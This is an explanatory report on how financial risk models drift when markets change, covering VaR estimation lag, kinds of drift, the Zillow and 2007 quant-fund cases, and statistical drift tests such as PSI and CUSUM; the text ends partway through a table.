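# Model drift in fast-moving markets: retraining triggers, fallback rules and human escalation for automated risk systems

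## What are automated risk systems, and what does it mean for their models to drift?

An automated risk system is software that turns market or customer data into a decision about financial risk, such as how large a position a trader may hold, how much collateral a broker must post, what price to offer or whether to lend. Banks, clearing houses, trading firms and lenders use these systems because the decisions come too often or too quickly for staff to make each one by hand. The system bases each decision on an estimate from a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to input data to produce an estimate. A model's builders fit it to past data. Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the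 data, or the relationships within them, later change.

### Four systems and the decisions they make

A bank's trading desk might hold $100 million of shares. Each evening a model estimates how much the desk could lose the next day, and the bank caps that estimate at $2.5 million. If the estimate is $2.3 million, the desk can keep its shares. If it is $4.7 million, the desk must sell nearly half of them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the international standard for banks that use their own models, requires an independent risk unit to compare such estimates with the trading limits in daily reports. Managers senior enough to order a sale must review those reports. With the supervisor's approval, the bank also uses related models to determine how much capital it holds against trading losses.

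A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade. When a member defaults, the clearing house must close out that member's positions at whatever prices it can get, so it collects collateral, called initial margin, in advance. CCP12 (2018), the industry's global association, describes the usual method, in which a model uses a period of past price moves to estimate the loss over the time needed to close out, often one or two days for exchange-traded products. The clearing house repeats the calculation at least daily. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) require margin that covers at least 99% of the estimated outcomes, and the chapter *Margins* in the UK's rules for clearing houses requires 99.5% for derivatives traded off-exchange. In April 2026, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) charged just over $11,000 in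 margin on the nearest Brent crude oil contract, more than double the level before the war in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Trading Costs Have Surged Since Iran War Began* (2026). Total initial margin at the Options Clearing Corporation in the United States reached a record $223 billion, according to Walker's *OCC initial margin hits record $223bn after 38.1% surge* (2026).

Trading algorithms work over much shorter periods. Suppose a model forecasts a share's price five minutes ahead, and the program buys 500 shares whenever the forecast gain exceeds the cost of trading. The firm also sets limits in advance: the program can never hold more than 10,000 shares, and it stops trading once the day's loss reaches $50,000. If the firm simply chose those numbers, only the forecast counts as a model under the Federal Reserve's definition, which excludes fixed rules with no theory behind them.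 The limits can still become outdated, because a cap of 10,000 shares permits twice the risk once the share's volatility has doubled.

Models that price houses or credit are slower. A company that buys homes for resale might offer $400,000 because its model predicts a sale at $430,000 in four months. A lender might refuse every applicant whose score implies more than a 5% chance of default.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

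The trading desk usually watches value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability. Suppose the desk ranks its results over 200 days, and the six worst losses are $6.0, $2.6, $2.3, $2.1, $2.0 and $1.9 million. The desk lost more than $1.9 million on five days, or 2.5% of the total, so its 97.5% VaR is $1.9 million. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond that point, here $3.0 million. If the worst loss had been $3.0 million instead of $6.0 million, VaR would be the same but expected shortfall would fall to $2.4 million. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology* describes VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss", which is easy to misread because VaR doesn't measure how far losses go beyond the threshold. For capital, the calculation chapter of the Committee's *Internal models approach* uses expected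 shortfall at 97.5%.

Suppose the desk's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a volatility (standard deviation) of 1%. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 times the volatility, or $2.33 million, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is almost the same, at $2.34 million. If volatility doubles to 2% overnight, both figures should double too. But a model that estimates volatility from a long window of past days will barely change its estimate by the next morning, so it will still give a VaR of about $2.33 million. The chance of a larger loss will have risen from 1% to 12%, or about one day in eight.

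### Covariate shift, concept drift and data corruption

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. For a lender, X holds an applicant's income and debts, and Y records whether the loan defaults. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which inputs turn up and how often. P(Y | X) describes what outcome to expect for a given input, and this is the part that a predictive model tries to capture. Covariate shift, in the definition that *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) takes from earlier literature, is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays as it was. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. (Many papers use "concept drift" for both and call the narrower sense "real" drift.)

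A lender that launches a phone app may see covariate shift. Younger people apply, but a 25-year-old with a given income and debt is no more likely to default than before. According to *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (2024), the effect on accuracy is typically mild unless the new cases fall where the training data were sparse or uncertain.

The oil market of spring 2026 was probably a case of concept drift. Bloomberg reported that ICE's margin on gasoil, the European diesel contract, more than quadrupled to almost $21,000, while the margin on Brent rose by a much smaller factor. A firm that hedges diesel with crude needs to know how far diesel moves when crude moves, and a ratio fitted before the war would probably have left it with too little cover.

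Data corruption comes from the pipeline, not the market. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) separates the true input, X, from the recorded input, X*. When a database fails to match customers to their records and fills the gap with zeros, X* changes but X does not. A price feed that loses its connection and repeats the last quote has a similar effect, making the market look calm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) concludes that adapting a model to corrupted data is an error, because the relation the model should capture is intact.

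A market event can be covariate shift or concept drift, depending on the model's inputs. Suppose volatility doubles. If the desk's model takes only the list of shares held, the distribution of losses changes for the same input, which is concept drift. If the model also takes an up-to-date volatility reading, the event only raises that reading, which is covariate shift, and a model fitted to enough turbulent days may still estimate losses well.

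The error rate alone does not separate the three. For the desk, the error rate is the share of days with an exception, meaning a loss above the VaR forecast, and quite different faults can raise it by the same amount:

| What happened | Volatility in the model | True volatility | Days with an exception | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% | 1% | None |
| Concept drift: the market's volatility doubles and no input reflects it | 1% | 2% | 12% | Refit on new data |
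| Covariate shift: the desk moves into riskier shares that were scarce in the fitting data | 1% | 2% | 12% | Add data on those shares |
| Data corruption: the feed halves the volatility reading | 0.5% | 1% | 12% | Mend the feed |

If the bank retrained its model while the feed was faulty, the new model would in effect double every reading. Once an engineer fixed the feed, VaR would be twice its proper level, and the desk would have to sell shares for no reason.

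Leest and colleagues measured how far a wrong guess about the cause of a data change can throw off an estimate of a model's accuracy. They took a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel, and estimated its current F1-score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) without the recent outcomes. When user behaviour really had changed, a method that assumes a changed population was off by only 0.01. When the researchers instead simulated a fault by zeroing the activity data in half the rows, the same method was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming no change (0.09). A method that assumes a change in how the data are recorded was off by 0.05 on the fault and 0.41 on the real change. The data were not financial, but a bank with a failed table join would face the same ambiguity between a fault and a real change.

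The speed of a change is also a weak clue to its cause. *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* associates abrupt changes with data faults and gradual ones with outside events, but this rule of thumb is unreliable in markets, where outside events can occur between one price and the next.

A model's measured performance can also fall by chance. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) considers a credit model whose scores separate good borrowers from bad ones less well than before. Wang checks first whether the fall exceeds sampling noise, then whether a new mix of products explains it, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes only the remainder to drift. Any cause missing from these checks could therefore be mistaken for drift, and they include no separate step for data faults such as a broken feed.

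### A regime change or a rare loss

Even when a 99% VaR model is correct, losses will sometimes exceed the VaR. The desk should expect two or three of these exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, and the chance of at least one is 92%. A regime change, by contrast, is an abrupt and lasting change in how the market behaves.

If daily volatility is 1%, the desk has a 0.13% probability of losing 3% or more in a day, which is about once in three years. If volatility is 2%, the probability is 6.7%, about fifty times higher. But volatility seldom doubles overnight. If it does so once in 500 trading days, the probability that it has just doubled is only about 9% after one 3% loss. A second such loss the next day would raise that probability to 83%. Real returns produce extreme days more often than the normal distribution used here, so a single large loss is weaker evidence than this calculation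 suggests.

November 2026 came close to the desk's example. The VIX index measures the volatility that option prices imply for US shares over the next 30 days, and traders treat a level of 16 as roughly a 1% daily move (UA.News, *US VIX rises by more than 11 points in a day*, citing CNBC). On 5 November the S&P 500 share index was down 3% during the session. The VIX rose from 16.61 to 28.18 in one day (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*). Those levels correspond to daily moves of about 1.0% and 1.8%. The spike faded within days, but the VIX surged again later in the month, reaching its highest level since March after the Nasdaq index lost over 5% on a Friday (Omni, *Börsens skräckindex rusar*, citing Reuters). By 1 December it had dropped 34% in a week (Duprey, 2026, *Cboe Volatility Index (VIX) Drops 34% in a Week*).

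A bank that refitted its model to the first spike would have been too cautious within days, but dismissing the spike would have left it unprepared for the second surge. Oil in the spring looks more like a true regime change, since margins were still more than twice their old level over a month into the war, but a bank can safely judge whether a change is lasting only in hindsight.

Old conditions can also return. *CaDrift* (2026) calls this recurrent drift and lists it alongside abrupt drift, gradual drift (old and new conditions alternate for a while) and incremental drift (conditions change slightly at every step). A firm that expects old conditions to return has a reason to keep its old model.

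### Label delay

More outcomes would settle many of these doubts, but they can be slow to arrive. Machine-learning researchers call the known outcome a label, and the time between a prediction and its label the label delay. A five-minute price forecast gets its label in five minutes, so a New York trading day yields labels for 78 non-overlapping forecasts. A VaR forecast gets its label the next day. A house-price estimate gets one only when the house sells, and a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan. A lender that grants 5,000 loans a month and judges them after twelve months will have made 60,000 loans under new conditions before it can fully judge the first month's.

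Evidence about a model can build up slowly even when outcomes arrive quickly. The desk learns every day whether its loss exceeded VaR, but under a correct model this happens on average only 1 day in 100.

Sadeghian and colleagues handle the delay by using two cutoff dates. They calculate accuracy and other measures that need labels only up to the most recent date for which outcomes are known. They run checks on the inputs up to the present, so these can detect a failed data feed immediately. However, Leest and colleagues point out, citing earlier studies of monitoring in practice, that input checks correlate poorly with actual losses of accuracy.

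### From suspicion to response

Repairs differ in how much of the model they change. Recalibration re-estimates a model's parameters without changing its design, as when someone on the desk replaces a volatility of 1% with 2%. Retraining fits the model again on newer data. For a simple statistical model this is the same as recalibration, but for a machine-learning model it may reset millions of parameters. Redevelopment changes the design, for instance by adding a volatility input. The Federal Reserve also mentions overlays, which are adjustments to the model's output.

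Recalibration can be routine, as with ICE's model for Brent, which updates daily and so raised margins steadily over several weeks of the war. It can also follow a periodic review, as when the US exchange operator CME raised its gold margin in November 2026 from 5% to 6% of contract value (from about $18,113 to $21,736 a contract), according to Sözcü's *CME altın ve gümüşte teminatı artırdı*. Redevelopment takes longer, partly because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's rules require banks to get their supervisor's approval before making significant changes to the models that set their capital.

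Staff on the desk may suspect a model is failing when exceptions pile up or a live volatility reading jumps. They check the data feed before changing the model. If the data are sound and the change looks lasting, the bank retrains the model and tests the new version before relying on it. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a process model for machine-learning projects, calls for a fresh evaluation of every update and a way to return to the previous model. Returning to the previous model helps when the new version is faulty, but it does little against a regime change, because the previous model was also fitted to the old market.

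The desk still holds its positions while the model is retrained and tested, so the bank needs a fallback rule that takes effect in the meantime. The rule could cut the desk's holding from $100 million to $50 million, which at 2% volatility brings the 99% VaR back to $2.33 million. But selling $50 million of shares into a falling market is costly, and the only evidence at that point may be two bad days. This is a case for escalation, which passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Sadeghian and colleagues' system likewise alerts a person when there are signs of drift but too few labels to retrain safely.

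## Why do these models fail when the market changes?

A model can fail after a market change because its estimates still rest on data from before the change, because the relationship it learned no longer holds, or because other firms are acting on similar forecasts and moving prices. Newer data will eventually correct an out-of-date estimate, but the correction may come too late for a firm that waits months to learn what a house sold for. Newer data can also mislead a firm when its competitors' forced sales have distorted prices for a few days.

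### The lag of the estimation window

When the trading desk's daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, its 99% VaR should rise from $2.33 million to $4.65 million. While the estimate remains at $2.33 million, losses will exceed it on 12% of days. How long this lasts depends on how the model estimates VaR from past returns.

Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, compared twelve versions of the common methods on 1,000 random currency portfolios between 1983 and 1994. The simplest method takes the last 50, 250 or 500 days, averages the squared returns and gives each day the same weight. An exponentially weighted average gives recent days more. With a decay factor of 0.94, one of the values that Hendricks tested, the rule is:

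new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (yesterday's return)²

Variance is the square of volatility. Yesterday has a weight of 6%, the day before 5.6%, and the latest 38 days together about 90%. If the desk loses 4% on the first day of the new market, the variance, in squared percentage points, rises from 1 to 0.94 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.90. Estimated volatility then rises to 1.38% and VaR to $3.21 million. A 4% gain would have the same effect, because the rule squares the return.

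Most days in the new market are less dramatic. The true variance has risen from 1 to 4, and on average the rule closes 6% of the remaining gap each day, so after n days the estimate averages 4 − 3 × 0.94ⁿ. After 11 days that comes to 2.48, a volatility of 1.58%. VaR is then $3.66 million, and losses exceed it on 3.3% of days, down from 12% but still more than three times the intended rate.

In historical simulation, the bank applies each of the last 500 days' market moves to today's portfolio and ranks the results. Five losses make up the worst 1%, so the 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss. This method has the advantage of not assuming a normal distribution, but it gives a day from two years ago as much weight as yesterday. When the desk loses 4% on the first day, that loss joins the top five, and VaR rises only to what used to be the fifth-largest loss, typically an increase of less than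 $0.1 million.

| Trading days since volatility doubled | VaR, weighted average (0.94) | Days with an exception | VaR, historical simulation (500 days) | Days with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.33m | 12.2% | $2.33m | 12.2% |
| 5 | $3.12m | 5.9% | $2.37m | 11.8% |
| 11 | $3.66m | 3.3% | $2.42m | 11.3% |
| 20 | $4.12m | 2.0% | $2.51m | 10.5% |
| 60 | $4.61m | 1.1% | $2.94m | 7.1% |
| 250 | $4.65m | 1.0% | $4.11m | 2.0% |

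These are typical values for normal returns. Random error in the estimates raises the exception rates slightly, from 3.3% to about 4% for the weighted average after 11 days. The gap between the methods is far larger. Historical simulation needs about 148 trading days, or seven months, to bring its rate down to 3.3%.

A shorter window would react sooner, but the worst 1% of 125 days is barely more than one loss. Hendricks points out that extreme percentiles are very hard to estimate accurately from small samples, which is one reason to use long windows with this method.

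The stock market crash of 19 October 1987 shows this lag in real prices. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, calculated the value-at-risk (VaR) that a 250-day historical simulation would have given an investor holding the S&P 500. The 99% VaR is the third-largest loss in those 250 days. The crash pushed the previous second-largest loss into third place. That loss was close in size to the previous third-largest, so VaR on 20 October was essentially the same as on the day of the crash. At the 95% level, losses should exceed VaR about once a month, but they exceeded it on 7 of the 21 trading days that October.

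Pritsker also examined a variant that gives recent days more weight in the ranking. For the investor who owned shares, VaR rose immediately to the size of the crash. For an investor who had bet against the index and made a large profit that day, VaR didn't change, even though the position had become just as risky. That investor's losses exceeded VaR on each of the next two days.

Both versions of historical simulation respond only to losses. Pritsker proved that their value-at-risk (VaR) estimate can rise only after a loss beyond the current VaR. If today's 99% VaR is correct, that happens on 1 day in 100. The exponentially weighted estimate rises whenever the market moves by more than the current volatility in either direction. Under a normal distribution, that happens on about 32 days in 100.

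Old shocks also stay in the window long after they stop being relevant. Suppose the desk's volatility falls back to 1% after 60 days. All 60 turbulent days remain in the 500-day window for another 440 trading days, or about 21 months. Throughout that time, historical simulation gives a VaR of about $2.94 million, which is 26% too high. Under the bank's cap of $2.5 million, the desk could hold only $85 million of shares in a market as calm as the one in which it held $100 million. The weighted average would be within 4% of the right figure 60 days after volatility fell.

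A bank that looks only at the average number of exceptions can miss both errors. In the last row of the table, the window contains 250 calm days and 250 turbulent ones, and VaR is $4.11 million. If the bank had used that figure on all 500 days, it would have had exceptions on 1% of them, as intended. Yet the figure is 77% too high for the calm days, and on the turbulent days losses exceed it twice as often as they should. Pritsker therefore distinguishes a VaR that is right on average from one that is right each day, and the daily figure sets the desk's limit.

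Filtered historical simulation, which Pritsker also assessed, is meant to combine the strengths of the two methods by rescaling old returns to today's volatility. A 2.33% loss from a time of 1% volatility would count as 4.65% once volatility is 2%. Pritsker considered the method promising but found that it needed refinement to handle changing correlations. It also relies on an estimate of current volatility, so it doesn't remove the lag in that estimate.

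### What faster updating costs

Recent data are much better after a jump, but relying on them all the time is a problem because most days bring no jump. Hendricks notes that relying on the recent past shrinks the effective sample and increases measurement error. In the extreme case, a bank that used only yesterday's return would have a VaR close to zero after any quiet day.

Suppose volatility stays at exactly 1%, so the desk's correct VaR is always $2.33 million, within its $2.5 million cap. The estimate will still vary by chance and will sometimes exceed the cap.

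| Method | Days to close half the gap in variance after a jump | Typical error in estimated volatility when nothing changes | Calm days on which VaR exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 500 days | 250 | 3% | 1% |
| Weighted average, decay 0.99 | 69 | 5% | 7% |
| Weighted average, decay 0.97 | 23 | 9% | 18% |
| Weighted average, decay 0.94 | 11 | 12% | 24% |

With the fastest of these settings, the desk would exceed its cap on about one calm day in four and would have to sell shares for no good reason, then buy them back when the estimate dropped. The noise also makes VaR less reliable. In a market that never changes, losses exceed the fast estimate on about 1.3% of days instead of 1%, because underestimates add more such days than overestimates prevent.

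Fat tails make this worse. A 3% fall like the S&P 500's during the session of 5 November 2026 would raise the fast estimate from 1% to 1.22% overnight, putting the desk at $2.83 million, well over its cap. If the market calmed the next day, half of the excess variance would remain in the estimate 11 days later.

So the right speed depends on what each mistake costs. A market maker that can sell its shares in minutes for a small fee can tolerate false alarms. A bank with a large holding that is expensive to trade may prefer a slower estimate and a separate rule for emergencies. Hendricks found that none of the twelve approaches was best on all nine of his criteria. His portfolios contained currencies but no options, so the detailed rankings may not carry over to other markets. But the conflict between speed and noise follows from arithmetic and would arise in any market.

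### When the same inputs lead to a different outcome

The desk's VaR model recovers because new returns arrive every day and the method for turning them into an estimate is still sound. A model that predicts house prices can be worse off because the patterns it learned may no longer hold. A company might pay $400,000 for a house that its model predicts will sell for $430,000 in four months. Part of that forecast is a learned pattern that prices rise by 1.5% a month. If prices stop rising, the house sells for about $405,000, even though its location and number of bedrooms haven't changed, and the company loses money after renovation and selling costs. This is concept drift, and because of the label delay the company may own thousands of houses before it notices.

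Zillow, a US property-listing company, came close to this situation in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business, launched in 2018, bought, renovated and resold homes. This required forecasting prices six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. In the third quarter of 2021, the business bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

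Zillow's forecasting error led to a write-down of about $304 million. The company said it had bought homes during the quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. At the time of the closure, Zillow was trying to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Measured against that average, the error was around 8%.

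Zillow lost $304 million on an 8% error because it chose to buy so many homes. If it had bought only as many as it sold, the same error per home would have cost about $95 million. Instead, Zillow Offers' revenue grew more than sixfold in a year, and the company couldn't renovate and resell homes as fast as it bought them. It had already stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, citing a renovation backlog and limited capacity. It also blamed capacity for missing its revenue forecast for the quarter. A backlog makes forecasting harder too, since a house that waits two extra months for a new kitchen sells two months after the date used in the forecast.

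The business had not been healthy before, either. The division that contained it lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020. Even stopping was slow and expensive. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It was no longer signing contracts, so it had presumably already committed to those purchases.

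Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". That is a weaker claim than saying the relation between inputs and prices had changed. The forecasts might always have been too uncertain for buying on that scale, and a rising market might have hidden the problem. Even without drift, a company that makes offers to many owners will tend to buy the homes it has overvalued, because those owners are the most likely to accept. The accounts show that the forecasts were wrong and that the scale of buying made the error costly, but not how much of the error was concept drift.

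The Covid pandemic gives broader evidence because it changed many relationships at once. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks about their machine-learning models, and about 35% said the pandemic had hurt the models' performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The sample was only 26 banks, so 35% is about nine, but those 26 held around 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*.

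Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause was large movements in the economy, including rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which lets a borrower postpone payments. Forbearance is an example of how a pattern that a model relies on can stop holding. Before the pandemic, a borrower who lost a job would often miss a payment, so a credit model could treat a clean record as a sign of safety. Once lenders allowed payment holidays, the same borrower might have had a clean record and no income. Bholat and colleagues write that both machine-learning and traditional models needed recalibration.

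The banks could describe the effect only as small or large, so the survey didn't measure how much accuracy the models lost or how quickly. Direct measurements of how fast financial forecasts decay in use are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, studied a related question using 48 weeks of cryptocurrency futures data, from August 2025 to July 2026. The model predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next five minutes, and it adjusted its final layer as each outcome arrived. Dutta tested the effect of regularly replacing this model with a version just refitted on the latest 28 days of data.

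The automatic replacements did slightly worse. Their log loss, a score that penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what then happens, was about 0.10% higher than that of the model left in place. The difference is small, but it equals roughly 3% of the model's advantage over a guess that gives all three outcomes equal chances, because short-term price forecasts are only slightly better than guessing. Every version in the experiment kept learning from new outcomes, so the result doesn't measure how fast a frozen model would decay. It is evidence that, at least in this market, a newly fitted model can do worse than an older one that has kept adjusting.

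### When many firms act on similar forecasts

A price forecast can change the price if enough money follows it. When many funds hold the same shares because their models rank shares in similar ways, each fund's risk depends on what the others do. Past returns show little sign of this risk until the funds all try to sell.

In August 2007 a group of US hedge funds that picked shares by computer model suffered unprecedented losses. Most were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and shorted others (sold borrowed shares) so that gains and losses from general market moves would roughly cancel out. Some of the most consistently profitable funds reportedly lost between 5% and 30% for the month to date. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so it is sensible to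 conclude that the risk models were wrong.

Because the funds didn't publish their positions, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, with larger positions in the shares that moved most. It makes money when the previous day's moves partly reverse, as they usually do. In 2006 it gained an average of 0.15% a day with a volatility of 0.52%.

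From Tuesday 7 August to Thursday 9 August 2007, the simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%. A VaR model fitted to 2006 data would have put the 99% daily loss at about 1.2%. The strategy gained 5.92% on Friday and lost only 0.43% over the whole week. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so the wider market does not explain why the losses began.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell a portfolio of this kind quickly, perhaps to meet losses on mortgage investments elsewhere. It sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had borrowed and sold. This moved prices against every other fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds hit their loss limits and cut their positions in the same way, which moved prices further. Once the selling stopped, prices largely returned to where they had been.

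A fund that borrowed heavily could lose money permanently even though prices recovered. Suppose it has $100 million of capital and positions worth $800 million, the eight-to-one ratio that Khandani and Lo use in an example. If the positions lose 3%, the fund loses $24 million. To get back to eight to one on the remaining $76 million, it must cut its positions to $608 million. When prices then recover by 3%, it earns only $18 million and ends with $94 million.

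The simulated strategy's history gave little warning of such a loss. Khandani and Lo ran it through August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing, and found that the turmoil in bond markets had little or no effect on its profits. By 2007, however, more money was following such strategies. Competition had helped reduce the simulated strategy's average daily gain from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. A risk model based on past returns does not measure how many other funds own the same shares. Rothman, an analyst whose 2007 research Khandani and Lo cite, concluded that the funds' risk models had understated the danger because nobody had calibrated them for quantitative managers "creating our own contagion".

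The explanation has reasonable but indirect support. In a follow-up paper of the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) ranked the companies of the S&P 1500 index on five measures that quantitative funds commonly use, such as the ratio of book value to share price. If funds were closing positions based on these measures, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares with the highest and lowest ranks, and from late July it was. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between shares, compared with less than 5% at every point before July.

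The same data led Khandani and Lo to revise part of their account. The selling seems to have begun in July, and the August losses were so severe partly because firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew their money from 8 August. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative and ask readers to be sceptical. They also dropped their earlier claim that insiders already knew what had happened, because even the funds involved may have seen only part of it. The Friday rebound is perhaps the strongest evidence that their conclusions are broadly right, since a lasting failure of the strategies would hardly have reversed in a day.

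The trading desk could run into the same problem. When its estimated volatility doubles, it must sell nearly half of its shares to stay under its cap, and other banks with similar models and caps will be selling too. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises everyone's VaR again, and clearing houses may add to the pressure to sell by calling for more margin.

Updating a model faster does not protect it when the market changes, and can do harm. For three days in August 2007, shares that had fallen kept falling. A fund that refitted its model to those days would have expected the pattern to continue and reversed its positions. If the fund had been using Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy, the reversed positions would have lost 5.92% that Friday.

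## Which statistical tests detect drift, and how fast?

Drift tests monitor either a model's inputs or its errors. Input tests can run immediately because they don't need outcomes, but inputs can change without making the forecasts worse. Error tests measure accuracy directly, so they must wait for outcomes. In both kinds, a more sensitive test gives more false alarms. For the trading desk whose daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, a good error test takes about eight trading days to raise an alarm, with one false alarm every eight years. That false-alarm rate assumes normally distributed returns. With more realistic returns, false alarms are at least ten times as frequent.

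### Tests on the inputs

Credit analysts mostly use the population stability index (PSI). They sort an input into bins and compare qᵢ, the share of applicants in bin i when the model was fitted, with pᵢ, the share now:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

No term can be negative, so shifts in different bins add up and never cancel. For the lender whose phone app attracts younger applicants, the calculation might look like this:

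| Age | Share at fitting (q) | Share now (p) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 25–34 | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| 35–49 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 50 and over | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.183 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a significant shift, so 0.183 calls for a closer look. Analysts usually trace these thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. These rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Other fields use different thresholds. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

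A fixed threshold also ignores sample size. Even without drift, a PSI with ten bins averages roughly 9/n for a batch of n applicants, which is 0.18 for 50 applicants and 0.018 for 500. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran a PSI test with a threshold of 0.2 for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. The test gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300.

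The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the lender's case, 35% of applicants used to be under 35 and now 55% are, so the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of new applicants, provided the older sample is much larger. That threshold is about 10 points for 200 new applicants and 1 point for 20,000. With large samples, a shift too small to matter can therefore still be statistically significant.

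The KS test is slow to detect drift in the desk's returns. When volatility doubles, the largest gap between the old and new distributions is 16 percentage points, which exceeds the threshold only after about 71 days of new returns. If the desk compares absolute returns instead, the gap doubles and the wait falls to about 18 days.

An input alarm doesn't necessarily mean that forecasts have become worse. If the app has caused only covariate shift, the lender's model may be as accurate as ever despite a PSI of 0.183. The PSI doesn't depend on how much weight the model gives to age, and it can't distinguish a change in customers from a change in measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on the whole population for marketing. Everyone then has one more enquiry on file, though nobody's finances have changed.

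Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. When prices rise, borrowers may struggle to pay even if their recorded incomes stay the same, and a test on inputs would not detect the change. In simulations reported in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a test that used only inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### CUSUM on the desk's returns

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small pieces of evidence until they pass a threshold. The desk gives each day a score, the logarithm of how much likelier that day's return would be at 2% volatility than at 1%. With the return x in percent and a normal distribution, the score is:

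score = 0.375x² − 0.693

The desk adds each score to a running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. While volatility is 1%, x² averages 1 and the score averages −0.32, so the sum stays near zero. Once volatility is 2%, x² averages 4 and the score averages +0.81. Six days in the new market might go as follows, with an alarm at 5:

| Day | Return | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
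| 1 | +0.8% | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.6% | +1.84 | 1.84 |
| 3 | +1.1% | −0.24 | 1.60 |
| 4 | −3.0% | +2.68 | 4.28 |
| 5 | +0.4% | −0.63 | 3.65 |
| 6 | +2.9% | +2.46 | 6.11 (alarm) |

The CUSUM sum takes about eight days on average to reach 5. Dividing 5 by the average rise of 0.81 a day gives only about six days, but most of the rise comes from a few large moves, which usually carry the sum well past 5. CUSUM reacts faster than a count of exceptions because it uses gains as well as losses, and a 4% loss raises the sum more than a 2.5% one.

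An alarm after eight days is most useful to a bank whose model adapts slowly. By then, an exponentially weighted average with a decay factor of 0.94 has closed about 40% of the gap between the old and new variance without retraining, whereas a 500-day historical simulation has barely changed.

The eight days also depend on the desk having guessed the new volatility correctly, because the factor 0.375 assumes a rise to exactly 2%. If volatility rises only to 1.5%, the score averages 0.15 and the alarm takes about 24 trading days. If it settles below 1.36%, the average score is still negative, so any alarm is due to chance. A rise to 3% takes less than four days to detect. The desk could design the score for a smaller rise, but the score would then take longer to detect a doubling.

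### Fat tails and the price of speed

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With normal returns this trade-off is favourable, because the delay grows linearly with the threshold while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The third column below gives the time between false alarms for normal returns at an unchanged volatility of 1%. The last column gives it at the same volatility for returns that follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model for daily share returns.

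| Alarm threshold | Average days to detect the doubling | Days between false alarms, normal returns | Days between false alarms, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 250 | at most 88 |
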